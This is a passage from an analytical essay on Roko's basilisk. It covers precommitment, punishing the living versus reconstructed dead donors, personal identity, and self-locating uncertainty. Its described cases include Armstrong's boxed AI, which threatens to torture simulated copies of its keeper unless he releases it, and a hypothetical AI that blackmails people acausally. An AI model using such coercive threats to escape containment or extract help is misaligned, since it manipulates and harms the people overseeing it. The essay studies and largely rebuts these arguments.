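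David Lewis, who sided with Kavka, replied in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different actions, so one can consistently be called right and the other wrong. Derek Parfit supported the same conclusion with an example in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it and knows what it does, realises that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make it rational to burn the manuscripts.

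Another objection, which MacIntosh credits to Mark Vorobej, starts from Gauthier's idea that people should act on whatever disposition serves them best. A disposition to retaliate serves a nation best only until it is attacked. After that, a disposition not to retaliate is best, so even Gauthier's ideal agent should abandon the threat. MacIntosh thought retaliation could still be rational, but only if the nation's leaders changed their desires so that they preferred to retaliate when the time came. Lewis, who had considered something similar, thought that acting on an implanted desire would be rational only in a minimal sense if the desire clashed with everything else the person wanted.

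By 1994 Gauthier had largely given up his defence of carrying out failed threats. He now thought that a person should stand by a commitment only if she expects to end up better off than if she had never made it. The toxin drinker passes this test, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Alice fails it, because pressing the button leaves her with $9,500, when she would have had $10,000 if she had never threatened Bob. A rational Alice would foresee this, so she could not sincerely make the threat.

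Gauthier allowed an exception for policies. A firm that retaliates against every competitor that cuts prices might lose money on one fight but still gain from the policy as a whole. Similarly, if Alice threatens many people and more than a third of them pay, she comes out ahead even after pressing the button on the rest. Gauthier excluded threats that would wipe out all the policy's gains if carried out. He also suspected that threats might never be rational in a world of fully rational people, because victims would adopt a policy of resisting.

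Lewis and Parfit seem to be right about single threats. The benefits of being disposed to retaliate don't become benefits of retaliating just because the same person has the disposition and acts on it. But this doesn't settle what a committed agent will do. If Alice has wired the button to press itself when Bob refuses, he will lose his money whether or not retaliating is rational.

### Why the AI is too late to commit itself

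The donors have already made their choices by the AI's first day, so the AI could not cause them to choose differently by binding itself then to punish them. Roko wrote that it "may have precommitted" to punish donors, which makes it sound like Kavka's nation or an Alice who has wired up her button. But the nation forms its intention before the enemy decides whether to attack, and the toxin drinker forms hers before the scanner checks it, so both intentions exist in time to cause the benefit. An AI that bound itself on its first day would be like someone who resolved to drink the toxin the morning after failing the scan. Changing its own preferences, as MacIntosh suggested for the nuclear case, would also come too late.

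The AI's builders could instead make the commitment in time, by programming it to punish everyone who had refused to fund them and announcing this while they were still collecting money. That could work as a threat, but it would be ordinary extortion, which the victims could report to the police. Roko was worried about designers who had no such intention and would be horrified by the result.

Gauthier's exception for policies looks more promising for the basilisk, because punishment might take so few of a superintelligence's resources that gifts from a few frightened donors could outweigh a great deal of it. But Gauthier's test compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never adopted the policy. The AI adopted its policy after the donors had given, so causally they would have given the same amount without it, and the policy uses resources for no benefit. The policy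 passes the test only if the AI reasons that, had its policy been different, people would have predicted something different and given less. This is the reasoning of timeless and updateless decision theory, and it is the only motive discussed here that is distinctive of Roko's argument.

The other motives are familiar from human affairs. A king who has won a civil war might punish the lords who stayed at home because he thinks they deserve it, because he wants their neighbours to take note, or because he swore before the war that he would. He was alive when they stayed at home and could have warned them. An AI with Roko's motive would punish people to whom it had promised nothing, even if nobody was watching and it agreed with Roko that the punishment was unjust. It would do so because it regarded its present choice as what they had been predicting. If their predictions didn't depend on that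 choice, it would have no reason to punish them. Yudkowsky observes in the Alignment Forum article that such an AI would much prefer that people believed the threat and that it never had to spend anything on carrying it out.

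## Whether the living or the dead would be punished

Roko expected the AI to punish donors who were still alive once it existed. In many later versions the donors have died by then, so the AI makes copies of them to punish. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* allows for victims who died centuries before the AI existed, and has the AI work out from first principles what they were like. In IFLScience's popular account, also called *Roko's basilisk*, the AI can recreate its victims as simulations and torture them for ever.

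Reconstruction means building a mind that resembles a dead person from records or inference, usually as a computer simulation. The prospect of reconstruction can influence a donor only if four conditions hold. Enough information about him must survive for the AI to work from. The copy must be the same person as him, or close enough. He must care, while he is alive, about what will happen to the copy. And making the copy must be possible for the AI and worth the resources it takes. Since the threat can only influence him before he dies, what he believes about copies matters more than whether he is right.

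### Three kinds of target

A donor who is still alive when the AI arrives meets all four conditions easily. His brain holds the information, nobody doubts that he is the man who kept his money, and almost everyone cares about their own future pain. The AI has to find out how much he gave and what he was thinking at the time, but it can read his bank records and question him.

Cryonics is the practice of storing a dead person's body or brain at a very low temperature in the hope of reviving the person later. A few hundred people are in storage, and none has been revived. Dying and freezing both damage the brain, and nobody knows whether what remains still encodes the person's memories and character. If it does, the AI would have far more to work with than the person's letters. It might repair and warm the original brain, and most people would probably accept that the same person had woken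 up. Or it might scan the brain and run the scan on a computer, which raises the same doubts as any other copy. Cryonics customers presumably care about whoever wakes up, since they are paying for that person's benefit.

Most of the dead have left no brain to repair. The AI would have to rely on what they wrote and recorded, what other people remembered about them, and their DNA if it could find any. A West Coast Stat Views blog post compares the basilisk to a vengeful God who brings people back to life to punish them. Unlike the AI, God is supposed to know everything about the dead already.

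| Target | Surviving information | Same person? | Would the target care in advance? | Cost to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive when the AI arrives | Complete | Yes | Almost certainly | Low |
| In cryonic storage | Unknown, possibly most of it | Probably, if the original brain wakes up; doubtful for a scan | Probably | Repairing or scanning a damaged brain |
| Dead and reconstructed | Partial, and less for earlier deaths | Doubtful | Only with certain views about copies | High, unless the AI is rebuilding the dead anyway |

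### Resurrection by simulation

In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin gives one of the more detailed plans for rebuilding the dead. He hopes a future superintelligence will bring back everyone who has ever lived, for their own good, and considers several ways it could do so. The AI could take a general model of the human mind and adjust traits such as sex and memories until the model behaved as the dead person had. Turchin expects the result to be rough, something like a very advanced chatbot. Or the AI could learn to predict each of a person's Facebook posts from the earlier ones, much as language models already imitate a writer's style. This would need a lot of data but no model of the brain.

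These methods might satisfy a grieving friend, but they are less useful for punishment, because carrying out the threat would require a copy that could suffer. A program that predicts what a man would have written under torture may feel nothing.

Turchin's preferred method is to simulate the whole of human history. The AI gathers all the evidence it can find, including writing, video, and DNA from graves, old furniture and soil. It then simulates the past and steers it towards the known results, so that Homer, for example, has to write the *Iliad*. When a simulated person dies, the AI records the state of their mind and moves them to an afterlife, which at first resembles the one their religion promised. There they gradually learn what has happened to them.

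Simulating everybody at once would take less work per person than simulating a few people. A realistic simulation of one life has to include the hundreds or thousands of people whom that person met, and most of this work is wasted if the AI wants only one of them. The AI can also use the same evidence for many people. If it learns that a town had a tower, it learns something about the mind of everyone who lived there. Turchin thinks that even a physical re-enactment, with biological people living on a kind of enormous film set, would need no more than one solar system. A civilisation that could use all the energy of its star could do this.

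A basilisk that only wanted to punish a few hundred donors would not benefit from this economy of scale, because it would also have to simulate the people around them, and perhaps much of their century. An AI that was going to resurrect everyone anyway could punish the donors with little extra computation, but an AI that cared enough about the dead to bring them all back would be unlikely to torture any of them.

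Turchin worries that a hostile AI might use the same technology to bring people back and torture them. He suggests that benevolent AIs could respond by making far more copies of the same people, a proposal that depends on what a copy should believe about which copy it is. He also argues that refusing resurrection for fear of an evil AI is self-defeating, because kind AIs might respect the refusal and evil ones would not. But if kind AIs respect someone's refusal, evil AIs hold a larger share of her copies without holding any more of them.

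### Information that no longer exists

RationalWiki's editors object that an accurate simulation of a dead person would need an enormous amount of data that no longer exists, and that nobody could recover it without reversing entropy. When a letter burns, the traces of its words scatter too widely through the smoke and air to be collected again. The information in a brain scatters in the same way when the brain decays.

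Turchin accepts much of this. He says we will never know whether Tsar Alexander I took part in the plot to kill his father, and that uncertainty about the past grows exponentially the further back one goes. His simulation might be accurate for people who died in the 21st century, but for those who died before some earlier date it would be mostly invention.

The AI probably could not make up for missing information by making many copies in the hope that one was right. Every unknown yes-or-no fact about a person doubles the number of candidates, so a million copies cover only about 20 such facts. Even a pack of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10^67 different orders, and a human brain has more than 80 billion neurons. If one of the copies did happen to be perfect, the AI could not tell which one it was.

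Turchin's answer uses the many-worlds interpretation, on which Roko's lottery scheme also relied. Bob wants to bring back his friend John but remembers only that his surname was either Smith or Simpson, so he tosses a quantum coin to decide. In half of the resulting branches he gets John Smith, the man he knew, and in the other half he gets John Simpson, who never lived in Bob's universe. Now suppose that in another universe, otherwise just like this one, Bob's friend was John Simpson, and that Bob tosses a coin too. Each man then comes back in half of each universe's branches, or once in total. Each Bob looks after whichever John he gets and trusts that somebody elsewhere is looking after his friend. When gigabytes of information are missing, the scheme needs something like 10^(10^9) participants.

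This plan for resurrection is at least kind to the strangers it creates, but it would be absurd as a punishment, because in half of the branches the AI would torture a John Simpson who had never refused it anything. The real culprit would suffer in the right proportion only if AIs in other universes were running the same scheme, so the AI would need an acausal bargain with them as well as an acausal threat against him. The most important facts for the AI to know would be whether John had foreseen the punishment and whether fear would have made him give more, but few people write such things down.

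A version of the basilisk posted on LessWrong in April 2026 avoids some of these problems by having the AI search for targets at three levels. At the lowest level, it examines its own planet, perhaps scanning the internet for evidence of people who considered its demands and defied them. At the middle level, it simulates roughly average human minds having the same thoughts, using data about real people to make them realistic. At the highest level, it simulates classes of beings who might be in a similar position, including aliens.

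The AI identifies actual people only at the lowest level, and it can do this much better for the living than for the dead. At the middle level, it doesn't need to know anything about a particular donor, but then it isn't punishing him. He would have to fear for a stranger who had once had the same idea. The AI would also be creating the offenders it punished. The higher levels become more worrying only if he suspects that he might be one of the simulated minds, which is a different argument.

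Lost information seems only to limit the reconstruction of people who died recently, but it almost rules out reconstructing those who died centuries ago. Nobody knows how good a copy a superintelligence could make from 30 years of someone's messages, photographs and recordings.

### Whether a copy would be the same person

Suppose the AI could make an excellent copy. On the biological view of personal identity, a person is a living human organism and stops existing when that organism does, so a simulation would be somebody new who wrongly remembered being the donor. On the psychological view, which goes back to John Locke, a person exists as long as the right chain of memories, intentions and character traits continues. Other philosophers think identity depends on some further fact, such as having the same soul, and they might have no way to tell whether the copy was the donor.

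Derek Parfit distinguished three versions of the psychological view by what must cause the continuity. On the narrowest version, it must have its normal cause, the continued existence of the brain, which rules out even an accurate reconstruction. On a wider version, any reliable cause is enough. A copy might then qualify to the extent that the donor's own records shaped it, but the parts the AI guessed would not count even if the guesses were right. On the widest version, any cause is enough, including luck, and Turchin's coin-tossing depends on something close to this version.

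By Turchin's test, a copy is the same person if it couldn't find out from its inner experience that it was a copy. He thinks a theory of this kind is probably true if there are no souls, but that doesn't follow, because the biological view doesn't involve souls either. RationalWiki attributes to Yudkowsky a similar theory, that a second instance of someone is the same person rather than a very similar twin.

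In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a little over half of the philosophers who answered thought that a person would die if a digital emulation replaced her brain, and only about a quarter thought that she would survive. The question assumed an emulation of the actual brain. Presumably even fewer would think that she survived if an AI pieced together a mind from her old emails.

RationalWiki also objects that the copy will by definition experience something different from the original, so it may no longer count as a copy. This is unconvincing, because people fear terrible suffering even though it would change them too. Duplication is a more serious problem. If the AI made two equally good copies of the donor, they could not both be him, because they would be two separate people. Parfit concluded from cases like this that psychological connection matters, rather than identity. Psychological connection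 comes in degrees, so it might be reasonable to care about an imperfect copy to some extent.

A case Bernard Williams described in 1970 suggests that most people's fears don't work this way. Someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but that he will erase all your memories first. Few people would find the erasure reassuring. They would still expect to feel the pain, even though the sufferer would remember nothing about their life. If fear follows the body, a threat to torture a living donor would frighten him even if he expected to lose his memory first, but a threat to torture a distant simulation of him might not.

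For the threat to work, the donor only has to care what happens to his copy, whether or not it would really be him. In the version in Tom Chivers's book, a perfect copy of your mind would essentially be you, so making one is equivalent to bringing you back to life. Someone who believes this has as much to fear from reconstruction as from living to see the AI, but someone who doesn't has little to fear on his own account, even if he is wrong. RationalWiki compares the simulations to voodoo dolls, which hurt only those who believe in them, and points out that accepting this view of identity gives anyone who can make copies of you a great deal of power over you.

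If the AI punishes people only because their predictions of the punishment could have influenced them, it has no reason to recreate a dead donor who would not have cared about a copy being tortured. The AI also has to know which donors would not have cared, and that information may have been lost too when they died.

If a donor instead cares about the copy out of ordinary compassion, as he would about any creature in pain, the AI does not need a copy to threaten him. RationalWiki's article quotes Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user, who imagined an AI called Egbert that will torture puppies unless a man called Tom buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. If Tom is compassionate enough, the threat to the puppies would be sufficient, and puppies are presumably much easier to simulate than Tom.

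### Whether the dead can be harmed

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. If he was right, and a copy of a dead person is somebody else, nothing the AI does to the copy can harm the dead person.

Many philosophers disagree with him. Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher held that events after a person's death can harm her by defeating interests she had while she was alive, as when someone breaks a deathbed promise or destroys her life's work. On their view, the victim is the person she was when alive. Pitcher argued that this doesn't require later events to change the past. If the world blew up during the next president's term, it would be true now that the current president is the second-to-last, and the explosion would not have to affect the present to make it true.

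On this view, if a donor strongly wanted no copy of himself to suffer, the AI could harm him by making a copy suffer, even if the copy was not him. The harm would be closer to slander than to torture, and would probably not frighten him into giving away all his disposable income.

If the copy is conscious, its suffering is just as bad whether or not it is the same person as the donor, and a benevolent AI would have to count all of it as a harm. But a donor who was unsure whether the copy would be him might have given its suffering only half the weight of his own pain. The threat would then have frightened him only half as much for the same amount of suffering, so the AI would do better to threaten the living.

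Governments have punished the dead to intimidate the living. Oliver Cromwell died in 1658, two years before the English monarchy returned. In January 1661, on the anniversary of Charles I's execution, Charles II's government hanged Cromwell's exhumed corpse at Tyburn and cut off the head, which it later displayed on a pole above Westminster Hall. Cromwell felt nothing, but some of the living people who saw this might have been tempted to rebel. The government needed to intimidate them, whereas an AI with no rivals would have no such need.

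### Why the AI might punish only the living

Even an AI that wanted to punish donors might not bother with dead ones. It would have to research and simulate them and keep the simulations running, and there could be doubt about whether a simulation was the same person as the donor. If the AI wanted to impress onlookers, seeing a neighbour punished would persuade them more than hearing about the punishment of a simulated dead person. A commenter under the LessWrong post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* thought that an agent which believed in this sort of blackmail would be too busy placating its own possible blackmailers to spend time punishing people who had died long ago.

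The long dead also had less to do with the AI's arrival. Charles Stross, a science fiction writer whom RationalWiki's article cites, points out that if the final AI develops from a simpler one that repeatedly improves itself, humans will have created it only indirectly. He compares blaming them for its lateness to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for not foreseeing what would become of her descendants.

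Reconstruction would also weaken one of a benevolent AI's reasons for making the threat. Such an AI would want to exist sooner partly because about 150,000 people die every day without it. But as RationalWiki points out, an AI that could bring back a donor to punish him could presumably also bring back the people who died before it existed. Suppose a reconstruction really restores the person with probability r. Each day's delay then causes the permanent loss of 150,000 × (1 − r) lives. If r is 10%, that is 135,000 lives, but the threat of reconstruction is weak, while if r is 90%, the threat is much stronger but the loss is only 15,000. Because the threat grows with r and the reason for making it grows with 1 − r, their product is largest when r is one half, and is then only a quarter of what it would be if both were at full strength.

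Some reasons for haste remain even if the AI can later bring people back. People suffer while they wait for it, and if humanity became extinct before anyone built it, no AI would exist to resurrect anyone. Roko's central passage was about the danger of extinction, so this objection weakens his version of the argument less than it weakens versions based on daily deaths.

The main objection to sparing the dead is that a threat confined to the living gives people who expect to die before the AI exists no incentive to help. A wealthy donor of 85 who thought the AI was 40 years away could ignore the threat. An AI that chose its policy based on how people would respond to their predictions of it might therefore have reason to punish the dead too, at least if older donors had a lot of money.

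Horosphere, a LessWrong user who takes the basilisk seriously, defended a similar view. When another user asked whether it could ever be rational to punish a copy of someone from the past because the original had foreseen being copied, Horosphere could see no reason why not. In principle this seems right. If a donor's prediction in 2026 can give the AI a reason to punish him when he is 80, it is hard to see why the AI would lose that reason if he died at 79 and it had a perfect copy of him.

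But the donor has to predict that the AI will go to this trouble. The more resources the reconstruction would take and the less certain it is to succeed, the more reason he has to doubt that the AI will attempt it, and the less he will give because of the threat. A policy of punishing the dead is therefore least persuasive to someone who will die long before the AI exists and leave few traces, because it would be hardest to carry out against him.

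### A worked comparison

Some invented numbers show how much the possibility of reconstruction could add. Suppose the AI is equally likely to punish a living donor and a dead one whom it has successfully reconstructed. If he is dead, there is a 10% chance that the reconstruction succeeds. He gives a copy's suffering half the weight of his own. If s is his chance of being alive when the AI arrives, the relative strength of the threat is

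s + (1 − s) × 0.1 × 0.5,

where 1 is the strength of the threat to someone who is certain to be alive.

For a donor with an 80% chance of being alive, this comes to 0.80 + 0.01, or 0.81, and reconstruction accounts for about 1% of the total. For a donor with a 20% chance, it comes to 0.20 + 0.04, or 0.24, and reconstruction accounts for about 17%. Reconstruction would account for more than half only for someone with less than about a 5% chance of living to see the AI.

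The result depends heavily on the assumptions about copies:

| Assumption | 80% chance of being alive | 20% chance of being alive |
|---|---|---|
| The donor doesn't care about copies | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10% chance of success, half weight | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| 50% chance of success, full weight | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Certain success, full weight | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the assumptions in the last row, it makes no difference whether the donor lives or dies. Some frightened readers seem to have made these assumptions, but they require a perfect reconstruction from incomplete records and complete confidence in a minority view of identity. The calculation also tends to overstate the threat to the dead, because it assumes that the AI would be as willing to punish them as the living, even though punishing them would take more resources.

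These figures compare how strongly a threat would affect different people. They are not probabilities of suffering. To get those, one would have to multiply each figure by the chance that such an AI exists and punishes anyone, and Yudkowsky put the chance that a Friendly AI would punish anyone at about zero. The gap between 0.81 and 0.24 is no reason for anyone to want a shorter life. Dying early would take away all the years a person had left and solve nothing, because the danger was never realistic. Anyone who is that frightened by the idea should talk to a doctor or therapist.

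### What shorter forecasts change

Many people now expect very capable AI much sooner than they did in 2010, which raises the chance that today's donors will be alive when it arrives. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a probability of between 35% and 65%, depending on the forecaster, that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

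Others are more cautious. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that he is less comfortable with METR's findings than he was in an earlier post, where he largely endorsed them. He thinks computing power for experiments is a likely driver of Anthropic's acceleration, and he argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. Reaching superhuman ability in every field may also depend on other things, such as collecting data in those fields, which METR's report does not cover. In late November, Patel hosted a debate between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. According to his summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil put the chance at around 20%. Erdil's median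 date for full automation was 2040.

The difference between these forecasts is large for older donors. Suppose a woman of 75 has a 90% chance of living until 2030 and a 40% chance of living until 2040. With the same assumptions about copies as before, the relative threat to her is 0.905 if the AI arrives in 2030 and 0.43 if it arrives in 2040. For a healthy woman of 30, the threat would be nearly the same for both dates. Shorter forecasts therefore make Roko's original version, with its living donors, more relevant than the versions with copies. If the AI arrives sooner, anyone who dies before then will also have died more recently, so more information about them may survive.

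However, all these forecasts are about ability. An AI could outperform every human expert without being a singleton, following CEV or wanting to punish anyone. A threat could also achieve less if the AI is coming soon. If it is going to arrive in 2028 with or without a particular donor's savings, frightening him in 2026 might bring it forward by minutes, if at all. If it were 50 years away, his money would have more time to make a difference, but he would be less likely to be alive when it arrived.

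The forecasts also don't solve the problem of follow-through, which means carrying out the punishment after the target has refused. LessWrong's own article *Roko's basilisk* objects that torturing people for past decisions would waste the AI's resources, and this applies to a living donor as much as to one who died a century earlier. If the AI arrives in 2028, it might punish him two years after his refusal instead of 50, but it would still be punishing a past decision.

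## Threats aimed at people who might be simulated copies

Someone who thinks a simulated copy of him would be a different person has little to fear for himself from an AI that makes one after his death, but he has more to fear if he might already be the copy. Philosophers call it self-locating uncertainty when someone doesn't know which of several subjectively identical observers he is. In this variant of the basilisk, the person deciding whether to help may be a simulation run by an AI that already exists, in which the year only appears to be 2026, and he will suffer if he refuses. The threat doesn't depend on his living until the AI is built or on a copy being the same person as the original, because he is worried about whoever he is now.

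The variant also requires weaker assumptions about his decision theory. If he is a copy, the AI observes his refusal and punishes him for it, so the refusal causes the punishment in the ordinary sense. Even causal decision theory (CDT) can then recommend obeying, much as it can recommend taking only one box in Newcomb's problem to a person who suspects that she is the predictor's simulation.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

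The best-known case comes from Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force saying that it has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both are now reading the message. If Dup performs the actions of surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

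Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, so before the message came he might have planned to ignore any such threat. Elga thinks this reasoning fails once Dr. Evil has read the message. Dr. Evil then knows that two people are in exactly his state of mind and that one of them is Dup, so he should be unsure which one he is. Let x be the probability that he is Dup, T how bad the torture would be, and V how much he values destroying the Earth. Surrendering is better if x × T is greater than (1 − x) × V. Elga argues that x should be exactly one half, so Dr. Evil should surrender if T is greater than V.

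He can't use his memories to tell whether he is Dup, because Dup also remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind. Elga compares him to O'Leary, a man locked in the boot of a car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. Remembering no earlier waking therefore doesn't help him tell which time it is.

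To get from "unsure" to "exactly one half", Elga uses a coin. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. On heads they let only Al wake up, and on tails only the duplicate. Elga thinks that whoever wakes should still give heads a 10% chance, because he has learned nothing about the toss. Now let a be how confident Al would have been that he was Al if both men had woken. Once he learns that only one of them woke, and by what rule, his confidence in heads should be

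0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)).

This comes to 10% only if a is one half.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that the argument is circular. Someone who began 90% confident that he was Al would become 50% confident of heads on waking, without inconsistency. He would stay at 10% only if he had assumed even odds from the start. They still consider even odds a reasonable default and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's usually involve confusing risk with uncertainty. A person facing a risk, such as the coin toss, has good reason to assign a particular probability. A person who is merely uncertain may have no reason to pick any exact figure, and Dr. Evil may be in this position about who he is.

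Neither objection helps Dr. Evil much. Even if he thought there was only a 10% chance that he was Dup, he would do better to surrender as long as torture was more than nine times as bad as giving up his plans.

Elga's principle applies only to people in the same possible world, and this limit matters more for the basilisk. He calls it absurd to extend the principle across worlds, because you would then have to think you were as likely to be a brain in a vat as to be living a real life. Dr. Evil knows that Dup exists because a perfectly reliable source told him, but someone who has only read about the basilisk has no such source. If he knew that copies of him existed, he could use Elga's principle to divide his confidence among them, but the principle gives him no reason to think they exist.

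Elga was not entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because it meant that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences like his and each facing torture if it surrendered. He would then have read the message, concluded that he was probably one of those brains, and refused to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions.

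Turchin proposes that benevolent AIs make far more copies of people than hostile ones do, which would start a similar race. Suppose a hostile AI runs a million copies of a woman and benevolent AIs run 99 million. If she knows this, she can be 99% confident that a benevolent AI is running her. But the hostile AI's million copies still suffer just as much as before.

### The AI in the box

In February 2010, five months before Roko's post, Stuart Armstrong described an AI that makes the same kind of threat to its keeper, Dave. The AI runs on an isolated computer and can only exchange text with Dave, who can release it. It first threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. Dave may not care about copies, but the AI adds that it will start them all in the situation he was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since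 then, and torture only those who decide not to let it out. It then asks how certain he is that he is really outside the computer.

If there are 3 million copies of Dave and he thinks he is equally likely to be any of them or the original, he has about a one in 3 million chance of being the original. If he is a copy, he can't release the AI, so agreeing to release it does no harm and saves him from a thousand years of torture. The real Dave reasons the same way and lets the AI out.

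In Elga's case, the Force has already made Dup, whereas the AI will make copies of Dave only if he refuses. Dave can't infer from the AI still waiting for his answer that he is the original, as one commenter did. Every copy would make the same inference and be wrong, just as O'Leary would be wrong at 2:00 if he always assumed it was 1:00. Refusing is strong evidence that Dave is a copy, because if he would refuse, millions of copies refuse along with him, whereas if he would release the AI, it never makes any copies and he is the original.

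Another commenter built a nastier threat on this point, in which the AI tortures the simulated people whatever they answer, and they need not resemble Dave. CDT gives Dave no selfish reason to release the AI, because if he is simulated, his answer doesn't change what happens to him. EDT seems to give him one. If he says no, he can infer that the real keeper also said no, since he is either the keeper or a simulation that exists only because the keeper refused. If he says yes, he may still be the keeper, with no simulations running. A defender of CDT would reply that Dave would be freeing a dangerous AI to get good news about himself, which is the same mistake as giving up smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

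Other readers doubted that the AI could make the copies, because it knows Dave only from what he has typed, which is nowhere near enough to rebuild his mind. But a copy can't compare itself with the real Dave, so the AI could invent a keeper with a plausible past. Elga rules this out by assuming that Dr. Evil is confident nobody can fabricate memories from scratch. If Dave can't be confident of that, he has to doubt much more than his own identity, because his knowledge of the laboratory, the AI's abilities and how copying works may be invented too. That knowledge was his reason for taking the threat seriously.

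### Ways of counting observers

Dr. Evil and Dave both receive a message. Someone who only thinks about the basilisk does not, so he needs another reason to suspect that he is a copy. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* suggests that having the thought might be that reason. The post imagines a person asking whether to do everything possible to create an observer who asks this same question and will suffer horribly if it answers no. Anyone who answers no may be such an observer, created by someone who answered yes.

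The author compares two hypotheses. In the ordinary world, there are about 7 billion people, and perhaps one in 10,000 of them ever asks the question. In the simulated world, those who answered yes have filled the universe with simulated observers, nearly all of whom ask the question. Asking it is therefore evidence for the simulated world, because a person is 10,000 times as likely to be asking it there as in the ordinary world. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor.

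A Bayes factor gives a probability only when combined with a prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in, and the author never gives one. If the prior is one in a million, multiplying the odds by 10,000 raises the probability of the simulated world to about 1%. If it is one in a billion, the probability rises to only about one in 100,000. The ordinary world remains far more likely in both cases, even though the evidence looks overwhelming.

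The author also admits that the argument would favour any hypothesis on which most observers share one's present thoughts. This is a serious problem. Suppose there are 10,000 questions, each of which occupies one person in 10,000, and that someone might have filled the universe with observers who are all asking the same one. Let q be the total prior probability of these crowded universes, split equally so that each has a prior of q/10,000. Whichever question a person is asking, the Bayes factor raises the matching hypothesis from q/10,000 to q and rules out the other 9,999. The chance that he lives in a crowded universe is therefore exactly what it was before he noticed what he was thinking about.

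The author replies that the basilisk question is special because people who answer yes to it have a motive to create more observers who ask it. This is a fair reason to give the question more than an equal share of q. How much more depends on how many people would answer yes and then gain the power to fill a universe with such observers, and nobody has any evidence about that.

The factor of 10,000 comes from the self-sampling assumption, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated. On this assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class. If the class includes every observer, then in the ordinary world you would have a one in 10,000 chance of being someone who asks the question. If it includes only people who ask the question, you are certain to be one of them, and the Bayes factor falls to 1.

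Under the rival self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all possible observers. A world then gains probability in proportion to the number of observers in it who are in your position. About 700,000 people ask the question in the ordinary world. If 10^15 asked it in the simulated world, the odds of that world would rise by a factor of about 1.4 billion. Bostrom objects to this reasoning with a story in which physicists are about to test two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A presumptuous philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true.

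The post's author later considered another view, on which each world contains exactly one observer who is "me", so the number of other observers doesn't matter.

| Way of counting | Bayes factor | Probability of the simulated world, from a prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling among all observers | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Self-sampling among people who ask the question | 1 | One in a million |
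| Exactly one "me" in each world | 1 | One in a million |
| Self-indication, with 10^15 simulated askers | 1.4 billion | About 99.9% |

Philosophers disagree about which of these methods is right. The method in the last row would make someone who is frightened by its result just as confident of any other story with 10^15 people in his position, including stories in which something good is about to happen to them.

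### An alien with an aligned AI

Humans probably can't model a superintelligence well enough to know whether it would carry out a threat. A newcomer to LessWrong tried to get round this objection by having a less intelligent being make the threat. In the newcomer's scenario, an alien in another branch of the quantum multiverse controls an obedient superintelligence. The alien has it simulate other branches, including ours, and watches a simulated woman think of this scenario. The alien then resolves to have the superintelligence create and torture a vast number of copies of her unless she takes some action X. She only has to predict the alien, whose mind may be no more complicated than hers, and since the copies share her experiences, she can't be sure that she isn't one.

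The newcomer argued that if the many-worlds interpretation is correct, an alien like this certainly exists in some branch. A LessWrong moderator replied that she should weight her possible experiences by how much of reality they occupy, and that those occupying a tiny share hardly matter. She answered that enough copies could make up for a small weight. They could in principle, but if the alien's branch had a weight of 10^-30 relative to hers, the alien would need to make 10^30 copies of her for them to count as much as she does.

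Other users doubted that the alien was any easier to predict, since people often fail to predict each other and nobody knows anything about how aliens think. The newcomer largely accepted this, and added that the woman would also have to model the alien's model of her. Even if the alien's mind is simple, it sees the output of a superintelligence.

One respondent argued that the alien likewise could never find out what was happening in our branch, because recovering that information from the faint interference between branches would take more computing power than physics allows. Its superintelligence might still invent people and torture them, but it couldn't know that it had copied anyone. One reply to a related scenario was that if the original can't receive any sign from the distant threatener, an exact copy can't either. Someone who did receive signs would know that she was in a simulation,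 and would be facing an ordinary threat from whoever was running it.

The scenario also never specifies X. The newcomer thought it could be almost anything, such as leaving the front door open on a Wednesday night, if that would eventually serve the alien's purposes. A respondent objected that the alien can't coerce someone who doesn't know what it wants. The newcomer replied that she was in danger anyway, because other aliens would want the opposite, so she would offend one of them whatever she did. But if she can't tell what any of them want, none can influence her with threats, so none has a reason to make the copies.

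### What the threatener gains from making copies

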